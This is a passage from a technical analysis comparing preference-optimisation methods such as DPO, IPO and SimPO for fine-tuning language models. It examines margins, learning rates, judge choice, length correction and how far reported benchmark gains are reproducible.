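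At τ = 0.001, IPO's target for ρ is 500. For two 200-token responses to reach it, the difference in log-probability per token would have to grow by 2.5. Few pairs are likely to reach the target in one pass at a small learning rate, so the finite target that distinguishes IPO from DPO would rarely limit ρ. IPO's good chat scores are therefore little evidence for a finite target. They suggest that, on this data, a loss that keeps increasing ρ for every pair works well as long as training is short.

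The same reasoning may explain IPO's low scores in the SimPO paper. If that paper's code summed log-probabilities, IPO's target was at most 50, and training would have stopped IPO from further separating pairs that DPO could still push apart.

### RainbowPO's tests on the v0.2 recipe

*RainbowPO* followed the v0.2 recipe closely. It sampled five answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each UltraFeedback prompt and paired the best with the worst according to the same reward model. It used two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The table gives win rates in per cent after one and three passes over the data.

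| Passes | Judge | DPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SimPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 48.0 | 37.4 | 41.2 |
| 1 | Llama 3 70B | 55.5 | 61.9 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | 43.7 | 48.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 3 | Llama 3 70B | 60.1 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 |

Two more passes over the training data halved SimPO's lead over DPO in length-controlled win rate when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and nearly removed it when Llama 3 70B was. DPO improved by about five points with the extra training, while SimPO barely improved. On this evidence, training every method for a single pass, as Meng and colleagues did, can put DPO at a disadvantage.

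In this test, *RainbowPO* tuned SimPO's γ to 0.1, with β = 10. The paper's formulas are inconsistent about whether β multiplies γ, so the margin requires the winner's typical token to be either 1.01 or 1.11 times as probable as the loser's. The v0.2 setting in the SimPO paper requires a ratio of 1.35. SimPO's margin term was very small here under either formula, so most of its lead over DPO must come from the other changes to the loss.

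*RainbowPO* reports weaker results for IPO than the larger search. After one training pass, IPO trailed DPO by about three points under both judges. In the component study, which trained for three passes, replacing DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss lowered the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 39.5% under GPT-4 Turbo but raised it from 57.8% to 58.1% under Llama 3 70B. The raw win rate fell under both judges. The best τ was again 0.001, but *RainbowPO* used a modified version of TRL, so this value may not be equivalent to 0.001 in the larger search.

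The component study also has a tuning problem. Its largest average gain came from dividing DPO's log-ratios by response length. The paper describes the learning rate as fixed, but its list of settings gives 3 × 10⁻⁷ for plain DPO and 10⁻⁶ for the length-normalised version. When Meng and colleagues trained SimPO on the same starting model, doubling the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ added about nine points. The higher learning rate may therefore explain some of the gain attributed to length normalisation.

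### The best margin for mathematics

On the mathematics tests, which are scored without a judge, SimPO did slightly worse than DPO and IPO with both Qwen models. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions and averaged the scores over four random seeds. SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points at each model size, and the standard deviations were 0.4 points or less. On the 7-billion-parameter model, more than half of the deficit came from school arithmetic, and on the 14-billion-parameter model, about 70% came from MinervaMath, a harder benchmark.

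This is also one of the few tests with a proper search over γ/β. The best value was 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger, both with β = 20. The required ratio of typical token probabilities therefore fell from 2.23 to 1.05, even though the two models came from the same family and trained on the same pairs. A fixed margin chosen on a small model may be a poor guide for a larger one. Since 20 was the highest β in the search, a higher value might have done better.

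### Gains that may not be real

Small changes in training procedure can change a score as much as a new loss does. *RainbowPO* reports 41.9% for DPO with one schedule for warm-up, the gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training, and 43.7% with another schedule at the same β and peak learning rate. This 1.8-point difference is about as large as γ-PO's length-controlled gain over SimPO on three of its four models. Either the schedule matters or two runs of the same method can differ by that much, and one run per method isn't enough to tell which.

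Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. On the v0.2 recipe, SimPO scored 53.7% in Meng and colleagues' test, 55.6% in Fan and colleagues', 50.7% in Jang and colleagues' and 48.0% after one training pass in *RainbowPO*. This range is wider than SimPO's lead over DPO in the original paper. Differences in training can't explain all of it, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% in the SimPO paper and 22.9% in *RainbowPO* before either team had trained it. Sampling settings may be responsible, since Meng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9, while *RainbowPO* used 0.7 and sampled only from the most probable tokens. Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper can therefore create or hide a gain of several points.

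Answer length can distort both raw and length-controlled win rates. On Mistral-Instruct, CPO, a reference-free method with a supervised term, beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6% to 21.0%, but its answers were about 50% longer. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate was 23.8%, against SimPO's 32.1%. In v0.2, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, and SimPO led by 5.5 points only after the correction for length, because DPO's answers were 13% longer. That lead may not be real if DPO's longer answers contained more useful information, since the correction would then have removed credit for it along with the judge's bias.

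On the Mistral models, SimPO's answers were 21% to 26% longer than DPO's, but SimPO still led after the length correction, so length can't explain its lead in the same way. Formatting is another possible explanation. Meng and colleagues compare two answers about how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation. DPO's is a numbered list, while SimPO's groups the signs under headings, which they consider easier to read. A judge that rewards headings would rate SimPO's answer higher even if its advice were no better, and the length correction wouldn't remove that advantage.

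The choice of judge can reverse a result, as it did for DPO and SimPO's raw win rates after three passes. *RainbowPO* cites nearly equal agreement with human judgements for the two judges, 68.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 67.5% for Llama 3 70B, which gives little reason to trust one over the other. SimPO also showed no advantage over DPO when Gorbatovski and colleagues used a newer judge, the 2026 model Kimi K2.5, to rate the Llama 3.1 8B models' answers on MT-Bench. Both methods averaged 5.31, and IPO averaged 5.22. MT-Bench separates methods poorly, however, so it could have missed a real difference.

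AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 versions from 2023. The AlpacaEval 2 score measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answer to its own. This made sense when the baseline was clearly stronger than the tested models. It is less informative once small models overtake the baseline, because a model can keep gaining by matching the judge's preferences. Meng and colleagues' SimPO version of Gemma 2 9B reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, well above the 55.0% of a later GPT-4 Turbo.

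Human voters ranked that Gemma model 25th on Chatbot Arena, up from 36th for the original and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Voters therefore noticed the improvement, though the ranking was more modest than the benchmark score suggests. Meng and colleagues submitted the SimPO model because it scored best of their models on automatic tests, so the vote compares it with the original Gemma and doesn't show whether DPO would have done as well.
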